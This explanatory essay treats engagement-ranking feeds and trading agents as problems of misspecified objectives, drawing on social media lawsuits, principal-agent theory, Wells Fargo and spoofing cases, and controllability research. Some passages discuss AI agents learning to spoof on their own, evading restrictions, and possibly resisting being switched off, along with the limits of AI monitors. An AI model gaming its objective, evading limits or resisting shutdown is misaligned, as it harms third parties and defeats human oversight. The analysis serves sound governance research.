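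Whether a tax protects users depends on its design. According to Brookings, Romer would charge nothing on the first $5 billion of digital advertising revenue and progressively more above that, while Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50%. In the example above, a 50% tax on advertising revenue would cut the owner's gain from $1 million to $500,000, so the owner would still make the change. Such a tax protects users only if it leads companies to switch business models, which is Romer's stated aim. A charge equal to the $3 million of harm would stop the change directly, but somebody would have to measure the harm.

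### The Los Angeles verdict

The externality view needs evidence that the company's objective harms people outside the company, and that the company would keep the objective after learning of the harm. Lawsuits against social media companies have produced some evidence of harm.

The first trial over one person's injuries began in Los Angeles in February 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said addiction to social media had caused her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. The jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, the Cyprus Mail reports. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies have appealed.

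Because the claim was negligence, the jurors had to decide whether the companies had failed to take reasonable care in designing their services and whether that failure had harmed K.G.M. They did not have to decide whether Instagram or YouTube does society more harm than good, or separate the effect of the ranking objective from the effects of autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll (feeds that never end). A company can also be negligent without having known about a harm and accepted it, so a finding of negligence alone does not establish the externality view's claim about owners.

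The companies deny that their products have contributed to depression, anxiety or a wider mental health crisis among young people. They also deny designing their platforms to addict young people, and say they have acted to protect them. In The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, a Meta spokesperson says of the litigation that "we stand by our record".

No later case over an individual's injuries had reached a verdict by early November 2026. The plaintiff in a trial planned for July settled with TikTok, Snap and YouTube and dropped his claims against Meta. In August a third plaintiff settled with TikTok and dropped her claims against the other three. Jury selection began on 28 October in a joint trial of claims by two teenagers, K.D.B. and S.J., who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with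 both teenagers, and Meta had settled with S.J. On 30 October Meta also settled with K.D.B., leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements, as reported in The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

Lawyers had selected these cases as bellwethers, or test cases, from more than 3,300 in the California state courts. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says bellwethers are meant to show whether similar claims are likely to succeed and what each might be worth. If all 3,300 ended in a $6 million award, the companies would owe about $20 billion. That would put a substantial price on the harm to users, but one verdict is a poor guide to the other cases. The settlements add little evidence because their terms are confidential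 and they involve no admission of liability. *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris) cites figures that Bloomberg obtained from unnamed sources, which put other settlements at $2 million to $2.5 million.

Gregory Dickinson, another law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win. He says they have a decent defence on causation, because a plaintiff can rarely show that a specific feature caused her harm, but they fear a massive verdict from an unsympathetic jury.

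Internal documents could show what the companies knew. Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner and critic of Snap, told Bansal that a trial would have made public thousands of documents detailing how the company "knowingly addicted kids". Because of the settlement, no jury will test her claim in this case. According to The Straits Times, the benefits of settling include keeping such documents private and executives out of the witness box.

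School districts are closer to the textbook case of an externality than users are, because they say they spend money on the effects of a service their students use. However, bearing an external cost does not always give a district a right to compensation. One small district in Kentucky was due to receive $27 million in settlements with the companies, but *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four other districts.

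### The argument that the systems serve demand

Unlike a school, a user of a feed deals directly with the platform and can close the app at any time. If she agrees to the exchange, the time she loses is not an externality under Korinek and Balwit's definition. Defenders of engagement ranking think her behaviour counts as agreement.

Their argument rests on revealed preference, the principle that what people choose shows what they want. Someone who watches a second hour of video could have read a book or gone to bed, but she knew her own circumstances and chose the video. An outsider who says the book would have been better for her is substituting his taste for hers. Engagement data records millions of such choices, so a feed that maximises engagement gives people more of what they have chosen, and the owner profits by being useful. A defender would also ask where the $3 million cost in the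 ranking example came from, given that users stayed longer after the change.

*Push and Pull* (2024) reports that advocates of advertising also defend it as fair, because free products bring new technology to people who could not afford a subscription.

A large experiment offers some support. For years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the news feeds of a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared how much money 53,083 people with and without advertisements would need to give up Facebook, and found no significant difference. In their 2024 working paper, they put the median at $31.95 a month and could rule out a median cost to users from advertisements of more than a tenth of that.

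Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that several of the researchers work for Meta. The comparison measures only how users feel about seeing advertisements, so it leaves out any harm to people who don't use Facebook. Both groups used a Facebook built as an advertising business. The result therefore does not show whether a feed built for subscribers would have been better for them.

The $31.95 is also hard to interpret, because each person was valuing the loss of Facebook while other people kept it. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research by Bursztyn and others on a "product market trap", in which people use a product they would prefer not to exist. Suppose each student in a group of friends is $2 worse off using an app that the others use, but $6 worse off if she alone stays away. They all join to avoid being left out, so joining doesn't show that they are glad the app exists. A researcher who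 asked what each student would need to be paid to leave would record a value of $4, although every student would be $2 better off if the app disappeared.

A similar defence of trading agents is that seeking profit can make prices more accurate. If a trader discovers that a share selling for $20 is worth $21, she profits by buying it, and her buying pushes the price towards $21. Other people can then use the more accurate price to decide what to sell or where to invest. The profit pays for the research, so an agent told only to maximise returns may also benefit people its objective doesn't cover. This defence doesn't apply to profit from spoofing, which makes prices less accurate.

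### The objection from editorial choice

The verdict against Meta and YouTube alarmed some people who don't want to defend either company. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Meta a terrible company, but he is concerned about Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The trial judge held that the law did not apply because the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

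Masnick thinks a platform's design can't be separated from its content. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but nobody would become addicted or sue. He argues that the features matter only because of the content they deliver, so liability for the features is in effect liability for the content.

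Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, argues that a platform's choices about how to present posts are a publisher's editorial decisions. Every search engine ranks results and every forum sorts its posts, even if it only puts the newest first. Masnick warns that if courts treat ranking and sorting as product design, small websites will face lawsuits over ordinary editorial choices, and Section 230 will protect almost nothing.

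This is a serious objection to a legal theory, but it leaves open whether engagement ranking serves users. The paint example shows that design does no harm without compelling content, though such content might still do less harm without the design.

### A model of users who want two different things

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) challenge revealed preference by describing a platform that aims only to make its users happy but fails because it infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

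The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
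- p is the probability that an item grips system 1, so that the user goes on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grip system 1. This takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs the user W. The expected benefit S and the expected session length T are therefore

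S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, System 2 wants two items on average and gains 2 from each, for a total of 4. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length T | Benefit to user S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
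| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | – | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Each unwanted item adds one to the length of the session and subtracts one from the user's benefit. A platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users will keep raising p until it reaches 0.8, where the user gets no benefit from the visit. If p rises any further, the platform's most engaged user suddenly leaves.

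The platform can't detect the problem from session length alone. Suppose sessions lengthen from two items to three. If p rose from 0 to 0.5, the benefit fell from 4 to 3. But if p stayed at 0 and q rose from one half to two thirds because the content held system 2's interest for longer, the benefit rose from 4 to 6.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which value rises with moreishness, as when more gripping videos are also better. If v = 3 + p in the example above, the user's benefit rises until p reaches about 0.29, then falls to zero at about 0.85, while engagement rises throughout.

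They prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If p is 0 but q rises to 0.75 and v falls to 1.5, the session doubles to four items and the benefit halves to 2. Revealed preference fails here even though the user never acts on impulse, because the platform measures how long she stays instead of how much she gains.

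Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the defenders are right when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Maximising engagement then gives users nearly the best result available.

The model also helps with Masnick's objection. Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay as a change that raises p, and say that its effect depends on the content. Autoplay would do almost nothing for videos of paint drying, but with content that already grips users half the time, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut the benefit from 3 to 1. On this account, Goldman is right that design and content have no separate effects to measure, but the design can still account for much of the harm.

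### Where the model is open to dispute

The decision to count only system 2's preferences is a value judgement. Someone who meant to go to bed at ten and watched comedy until midnight may say the next day that it was a good evening. In the model, those two hours count as a loss, because items that system 2 did not plan to watch have a value of zero. A defender of revealed preference could reply that Kleinberg and colleagues have simply favoured the person's more respectable preferences.

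Part of the revealed-preference argument holds even in this model. System 2 decides whether to visit and estimates the benefit correctly, so anyone who visits expects to be no worse off than if the platform did not exist. The model therefore supports the claim that platforms give users less than they could, but not the stronger claim, made in the lawsuits, that using them makes people ill. To support that claim, the model would have to include users who misjudge what a visit will do to them, as a child might.

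Users in the model also never change, so it leaves out the kind of influence that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habits may play a major part in overuse, and that they do not fully model addiction, in which past consumption alters later enjoyment.

The assumption of a benevolent platform isolates the effect of misreading users, but critics of advertising would reject it as a description of Meta. An owner paid for session length has less reason to find out whether p or q has risen. Finally, the model is theoretical and includes no measurements from a real feed.

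### Who the principal is, and what the owner would do

Two examples from Korinek and Balwit help separate these views from the specification view. In both, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. In one, Mark is dismayed, and the system has failed him because he specified his goal too narrowly. In the other, he finds out about the polarisation and does not change course. That system has done what he wanted, but it has failed everyone else.

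The software and its effects could be the same whether or not the owner would change the objective on learning what it does. If he would, better measurement and a better formula may be enough. If he wouldn't, a system that more faithfully does what he wants will not help the public, and someone has to change his incentives or restrict what he may do.

The answer can be a matter of degree. In the opening example, the owner gains $1 million and users lose $3 million. An owner will reverse the change if he gives a dollar of users' losses more than a third of the weight he gives a dollar of profit, and will keep it if he gives them less. The answer can also differ within a company, since an executive may accept a result that dismays an engineer. In August 2026, Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use when it settled with most US states. A change made under legal pressure like this does not show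 that the original objective was a mistake, because the owner may still want what he always wanted and have made the change only to avoid legal penalties.

People who think the systems serve demand regard the user as the principal, and think the owner's wishes matter only as a means of serving the user's. They still have to explain which of the user's wishes count when she wants to stop watching but keeps watching.

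The same test applies to a trading firm that discovers its agent has been spoofing. The profit objective was misspecified if the firm's owner would have stopped the spoofing even where it was legal, but it was the objective he wanted if he stops it only because he fears a fine.

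## The comparison with human agents paid by a measure

Employers had trouble with narrow objectives long before recommenders existed. A salesperson paid on commission, for example, may neglect any part of the job that earns no commission. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with different interests and can reward only what the principal can observe. If a ranking objective works like a pay scheme, research on pay should help with feeds and trading agents. That research explains well why narrow measures go wrong, but many of its remedies are harder to transfer because they rely on the agent being a person.

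### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Kerr (1975) gave the pattern its usual name in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. According to *Reward Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, his examples of organisations whose rewards work against their stated goals come from politics, war, business and public services. A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their publications fits the pattern. In an updated version, Kerr (1995) writes that most organisms find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, and often do almost nothing else.

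Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that rewarding one thing while hoping for another is often sensible. Organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals, so they may reward one and still hope for the other. This works only if employees know what the organisation hopes for. They can learn it from colleagues, meetings and their own idea of the job, but a recommender trained on watch time receives only the watch time.

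### Why a strong bonus can be worse than none

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model the problem mathematically. Their agent divides effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. The model explains why a firm might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives.

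Suppose a bank employee works 8 hours a day. An hour of selling is worth 20 to the bank and an hour of customer service is worth 30, but the bank can count only sales.

| Pay | Selling | Service | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, time split evenly | 4 hours | 4 hours | 80 + 120 = 200 |
| Bonus on sales alone | 8 hours | 0 hours | 160 + 0 = 160 |

The bonus reduces the employee's value to the bank by 40 a day, not counting the bonus itself. She works as long as before and sells twice as much, so the sales figures look excellent. The loss comes from her response to the bonus, since an employee who ignored it would still be worth 200.

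The result depends on how many hours she would work without a bonus. If she worked only 6 hours on a flat wage and split them evenly, the bank would get 150, and the bonus would be the better choice. At 6.4 hours, the two schemes would give the bank the same amount. Encouraging sales is worthwhile if each extra hour of selling displaces less than two thirds of an hour of service, but in the table it displaces a full hour.

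Holmstrom and Milgrom also apply their model to the design of jobs. The bank could assign selling to one employee and service to another, so that a seller on commission would have no service hours to spend on selling instead.

A flat wage works because people bring habits, pride and a sense of duty to a job, and software has no equivalent. If a recommender received the same reward whatever it showed, its training algorithm would have nothing to learn from. Weakening the incentive doesn't help either. An employee offered a smaller bonus may act mainly on other motives, but halving every weight in a ranking formula leaves the order of the posts unchanged. A designer has to change the weights relative to each other, add terms, or limit how hard the system optimises.

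### False accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, pressed its branch staff to sell more products to existing customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, thousands of employees provided millions of accounts or products to customers under false pretences or without their consent. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into these practices. In 2012, while its managers were demanding sales volume, the bank published a statement of its values that included the words "We start with what the customer needs".

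People inside the bank called the methods "gaming". Between 2002 and 2016, employees forged customers' signatures, created PINs to activate unauthorised debit cards, and moved customers' money into accounts the customers had not asked for. Some also changed customers' contact details so the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys.

The employee in the worked example sells real products, whereas many staff at Wells Fargo faked the measured output, which is the pretence Kerr had in mind. An extra measure helps only if the agent can't control it. The surveys could have served as one, covering the service that the quotas left out, but staff could interfere with those too.

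By 2002, top managers in the bank's retail division knew of these practices and knew that the sales goals were making them worse. An internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004. Senior leaders kept the unrealistic goals, accepted the misconduct as a normal part of doing business, and told the board that individuals were to blame. The quotas were no longer an innocent mistake in specification once leaders kept them despite knowing their effects, even if they had been one in 1998, when the bank began to put more weight on sales volume.

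They were also agents, who answered to a board and shareholders. Of the $3 billion settlement, $500 million was for investors. After the scandal became public in 2016, the bank fired thousands of employees (ConsumerAffairs, *Wells Fargo settles fake account scandal for $3 billion*) and two chief executives left (WHYY, *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to resolve probes into fake accounts*).

### Navinder Sarao's false orders

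Navinder Singh Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally between 2009 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes Navinder Singh Sarao's automated program in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps from the best offer, and moved them as the market moved so that hardly anyone could accept them. Other traders saw heavy selling pressure, the price fell, and Sarao bought.

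The program ran for almost four and a half hours on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", a sudden plunge in share prices. It changed its orders more than 81,000 times but traded only 81 contracts. Its orders made up between 20% and 29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day. Regulators had found that this kind of imbalance, together with other events, helped cause the crash.

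The court ordered the trader to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received only a year of home detention, after four months in a London jail, because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

Unlike the bank employees, Sarao traded through his own company, so no employer had given him a badly chosen measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a textbook solution for some misaligned agents, which is to sell them the project. The agent pays a fixed sum and keeps all the returns, and so has an incentive to choose the most productive action. A bank employee who bought her branch would stop neglecting service, because the 30 an hour would be hers. Sarao already owned his project, but the losses of the traders who believed his orders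 were an externality, which no arrangement between a principal and an agent takes into account.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, who works in law and economics, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

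They match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in objectives. The last column of the table shows how four of these reasons apply to feeds.

| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in an objective | Example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the event | Nobody foresaw the side effect | A new video format keeps children up at night |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering more terms costs too much | A separate rule for every kind of misleading headline |
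| A court could not verify the fact | No known method can train on the fact | Whether a user was glad to have spent the evening watching |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward | Weights that the platform expects to change next month |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. Designers should therefore look for the best incomplete objective, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. This weakens the version of the specification view in which a careful enough designer would have got the objective right.

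People manage with incomplete contracts because culture and law supply the missing terms. A farmer selling peas knows without being told that the buyer wants edible ones, and if the two disagree, a court can read that term into the contract. An ordinary learning system has only the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building systems that can draw on norms and law as people do.

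Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also qualify the comparison with employees. An employee has his own interests, while a designer chooses a machine's goal, so the machine's goal should in principle match the designer's. But a misspecified reward makes the two conflict, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a machine with such a reward "weakly strategic". The machine needs no desire to deceive anyone, so the term can apply even to a simple ranker.

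### What a broker understands and a reward formula omits

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) also draws on the common law of agency, the rules that courts in countries such as the United States and Britain have developed for people who act on behalf of others. In its example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which products the agent may sell, which customers it may target or what it may tell them.

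A human agent given the same instruction would have duties that limit how she could interpret it. She would have to obey the law, read the request reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. She would also owe the principal loyalty, so he would not have to list every way she might exploit a gap in his wording. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws a parallel between an agent's implied authority and attempts to align AI with human values. It finds that computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with.

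A client who tells a human broker to maximise returns has not authorised spoofing, and both of them know it. The same instruction written as a reward formula does not rule out spoofing. Kolt writes mainly about agents built on language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and may well infer unspoken limits from their training text. Rankers and trading agents that learn from a numerical reward have less information from which to infer those limits. Even if a system can state a norm correctly, its objective may not include a term for following it.

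Loyalty to a single principal would achieve only what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, but Kolt wants AI agents to serve wider interests as well. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of US agency law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and Kolt does not claim that the common law already treats software as an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that approaches like this leave out civil, religious and customary law.

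### Where machines are harder to govern

The plainest difference is that human traders can fear punishment. Sarao made $12.8 million and had to pay about $38.6 million, so a trader who cared only about money would lose money on average by spoofing on those terms if the chance of being caught exceeded about one in three. Jail, disgrace and the loss of a career would deter most people even if the chance were much lower. None of these would deter a trading agent unless somebody encoded the cost of the penalty in its algorithm, as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argue in work that Kolt cites.

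Designers could try to give software interests of its own so that fines would affect it, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to favour itself over its principal, which is the conflict agency law exists to control. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Speed also makes supervision harder. Sarao's program changed its orders about five times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each change. Kolt discusses using other AI systems as monitors, which could keep up but may have the same weaknesses as the systems they monitor. He also points out that monitoring only identifies misconduct, so someone still has to act on the findings.

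Human agents and AI systems also differ in scale. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees took part in the misconduct, and each could have refused or reported it. A platform can serve the same ranking model to all its users, so one badly chosen weight affects everyone at once, without relying on many employees who could each object.

### Where machines are easier to govern

Software can record everything it does. Kolt notes that developers can also examine the system's design and training data and run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. An engineer who suspects that the weight on replies promotes hostile posts can rank yesterday's candidate posts again with a lower weight and compare the two feeds. The bank had no equivalent way to test how its employees would have behaved in 2004 under lower sales quotas.

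A bad objective is also quicker to correct in an AI system than in a workforce. A manager who wants staff to sell honestly has to persuade, retrain or replace thousands of people, some of whom have careers to protect and past misconduct to hide. A company can change a ranking formula for every user in one release. It can retrain a trading agent without using pay to change its behaviour, and a typical ranker has no stake in keeping its old weights.

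These advantages belong mostly to the company that runs the system. Kolt calls current AI agents black boxes because researchers understand little about how the underlying models work and outsiders know little about how companies build and test them. Some agents write out intermediate reasoning, but it may not match what produced their decisions. He recommends activity logs, identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, and more access for outside auditors.

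Good records don't make anyone act on them. Wells Fargo's leaders ignored their investigators' warnings for years. A platform with complete logs could also ignore what they showed if the harm fell on others.

Kolt suggests that the trouble with human agents is usually motivation, whereas AI agents often lack competence, as when a customer service system gives wrong answers about an unfamiliar case. Engagement ranking fits neither description well, because a feed that finds the video a tired user can't stop watching is highly competent and has no disloyal motive. A better comparison is the bank employee in the table, who did exactly what the bonus rewarded.

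### Laws that turn on intent

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, says that the two main requirements for market manipulation under US law, intent and a manipulative act, may be difficult to prove for certain kinds of AI. Spoofing is an especially difficult case because honest traders also cancel many orders, and only the intention to cancel makes an order false.

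Sarao's use of software did not protect him. His program kept large orders just away from the market price, which is hard to explain unless he meant to avoid trading. Intent is harder to prove if a firm rewards an agent only for profit and the agent learns to spoof by itself. The firm has written no instruction to deceive, and the software has no guilty mind that a court could recognise. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) reports the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's view that the builder might escape responsibility under US rules. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) makes the related point that offences defined by intent shield the owner who profits from an algorithm.

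Practising lawyers see the same gap. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) lists proving intent among the main difficulties for regulators when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" means a guilty state of mind) says prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead.

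One proposal is to drop the test of intent. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, which examines the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, considers defining manipulation by its harm to the market. Such a test would cover a firm whose agent had learned to spoof, but it would also need to excuse a pension fund that honestly sells a large holding and pushes the price down. Carroll and colleagues report a warning that removing intent from the law, particularly from criminal law, is not straightforward.

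Negligence is another possible basis for liability. Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A regulator would then ask whether the firm had tested its agent for spoofing, rather than what anyone had intended. The *Restatement* limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits software that behaves unpredictably. But firms will find it harder to call learned spoofing unforeseeable as researchers publish more demonstrations of it.

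No equivalent of the law on spoofing applies to recommenders. Carroll and colleagues say that rules on manipulation could come from contract, tort, competition, consumer or employment law, which makes it difficult to give a consistent legal account of manipulation. The Los Angeles verdict was based on negligence, which does not require proof of intent.

### Who answers for the software

Many legal scholars hold that people remain responsible however independently an AI system acts. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. Without that principle, a firm could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that applying agency law naively would have this effect, because a principal's liability depends on how much control they exercise.

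*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how such a firm might defend itself by saying that it neither directly controlled nor foresaw its system's decisions. Wells Fargo's leaders gave their board a similar defence when they blamed individual employees for the results of the sales model. Blaming the software is even harder to justify, because the employees could have refused, while the ranking model only applied the weights its owners gave it.

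Several companies may share the work of building, supplying and running a system, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For a feed or a trading agent, the platform or trading firm usually meets both criteria, because it chose the objective, can change it, and receives the income.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this is not enough, and that even when the human principals are solvent and within a court's reach, the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, as it does with human employees who commit wrongs. The argument depends on agents having goals of their own and pursuing them in ways their principals can't predict. Future systems may fit that description better than today's rankers do. A ranker has no assets to lose and no plans that a penalty could upset,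 so a court that wants a different feed has to direct its order at the company that sets the weights.

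## The case for controllability

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers will almost never write a complete objective. Many researchers who accept this propose making systems controllable, so that people can deal with an objective's faults after deployment. Suppose a platform launches a video format that keeps children awake. The designers could have prevented this through the objective alone only if they had foreseen the format and its effect on sleep, and given sleep the right weight in the ranking formula. Correcting the problem only requires that somebody notice children are sleeping less and that the platform be able to change the feed.

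Correction comes after some of the harm, so it works best for harms that build up slowly and can be undone. A trading agent could lose a firm's capital in minutes, before anyone worked out what was wrong. For harms like that, people need to set limits in advance.

### Observing, correcting, restricting and stopping

Controllability is people's ability to observe, correct, restrict and stop a system while it runs, whatever objective it pursues. The table gives an example of each.

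| Part | Feed | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Log what each user saw and why, and survey users about their sleep | Log every order, change and cancellation, as well as the profit |
| Correct the objective | Lower the weight on replies | Raise the risk penalty λ, or charge the agent for cancelled orders |
| Restrict actions | Turn off autoplay after 10 p.m. | Cap the agent's holdings and its orders per second |
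| Stop | Replace the ranked feed with a chronological list | Cancel all open orders and block new ones |

Platforms and exchanges already use versions of most of these.

Restricting a system doesn't require anyone to know what its objective has left out. A cap on a trading agent's holdings, for example, limits the damage from a fault that nobody has discovered yet. But the system still pursues the same objective and may find a way round the restriction. An agent barred from cancelling an order within one second could learn to cancel after 1.1 seconds. Correcting the objective removes the incentive to get round the restriction, but someone has to find the fault first.

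Stopping these systems also takes some planning. A trading agent that stops still holds its shares, which may keep falling, so the firm has to decide in advance who will sell them. A platform that turns off its recommender still needs another way to order posts.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, give a similar definition for AI agents built on language models. People with the proper authority must be able to interrupt, override, redirect and constrain the system while it is running, and it must work normally when nobody intervenes. They list five properties that such a system needs, and all five apply to a trading agent:

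- *Authority*: a risk manager's order to stop buying outranks the pursuit of profit.
- *Interruptibility*: the halt takes effect in time to prevent further damage.
- *Runtime enforceability*: the firm's software blocks forbidden orders, so the firm doesn't have to rely on training to discourage them.
- *Persistence*: the restriction stays in force through later trades and retraining.
- *Auditability*: the firm keeps a record of each intervention that others can inspect.

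### How control differs from alignment

Li and colleagues say that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is whether people can still intervene when that default is inadequate, disputed or unsafe. A system can have either property without the other. A ranker that maximises clicks is badly aligned with its users but controllable if engineers can change its weights in an hour. If a ranker suited its users perfectly but nobody could change it, it would stop being aligned once their needs changed.

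Li and colleagues argue that people need control most when alignment is imperfect or uncertain. This is their answer to the objection that a failure of control is only a failure of alignment, since a well-aligned system would stop when asked. Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment also supports control, because a feed's ranker could be perfectly aligned with its owner and still harm its users. Users and regulators would then want some control over it even if the owner had no complaint.

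Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people instead of machines. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out anything that would happen anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it.) On their account a person or organisation needs four things to be in control:

- It can set goals, and change them when they fail or no longer serve their purpose.
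- It has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs its plans, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety.
- The parts of the system it uses pursue goals that are sufficiently aligned with its own.

Alignment is therefore one ingredient of control here, whereas Li and colleagues treat the two as separate properties.

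The capacity requirement includes speed. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which could not keep a room comfortable however powerful the heating. A risk manager who reviews a trading agent every evening has the same problem if the agent can do its damage by midday. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A safety team with the power to suspend a ranking model adds little control if its managers never let it use that power.

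Control in this sense always belongs to a particular person or organisation. A platform may have complete control of its ranker while a user has lost control of how long she watches. Chin and colleagues list recommenders that radicalise people as one way AI can lead people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones. In such a case the user loses control without the software gaining any, and the platform's stop button helps her only if somebody there chooses to press it.

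### Updating an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved how much harm a fixed, incomplete proxy can do, also make a mathematical argument for correction. They extend their model so that a person checks on the system at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

The four-attribute feed starts with the values used earlier, with revenue and quality at 1, diversity and well-being at 7, and total benefit at 16. The designers can put only two attributes in the proxy. At each check, they should choose the two with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra benefit per unit of resources. In this feed, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the attributes with the lowest values come first. At the start, revenue and quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being each have about 0.07.

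The system therefore first raises revenue and quality and lowers diversity and well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and total benefit is at its maximum of 20. The designers then switch the system off. If they notice too late, when revenue and quality are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, they can put the latter two in the proxy instead, and the system will reverse the damage.

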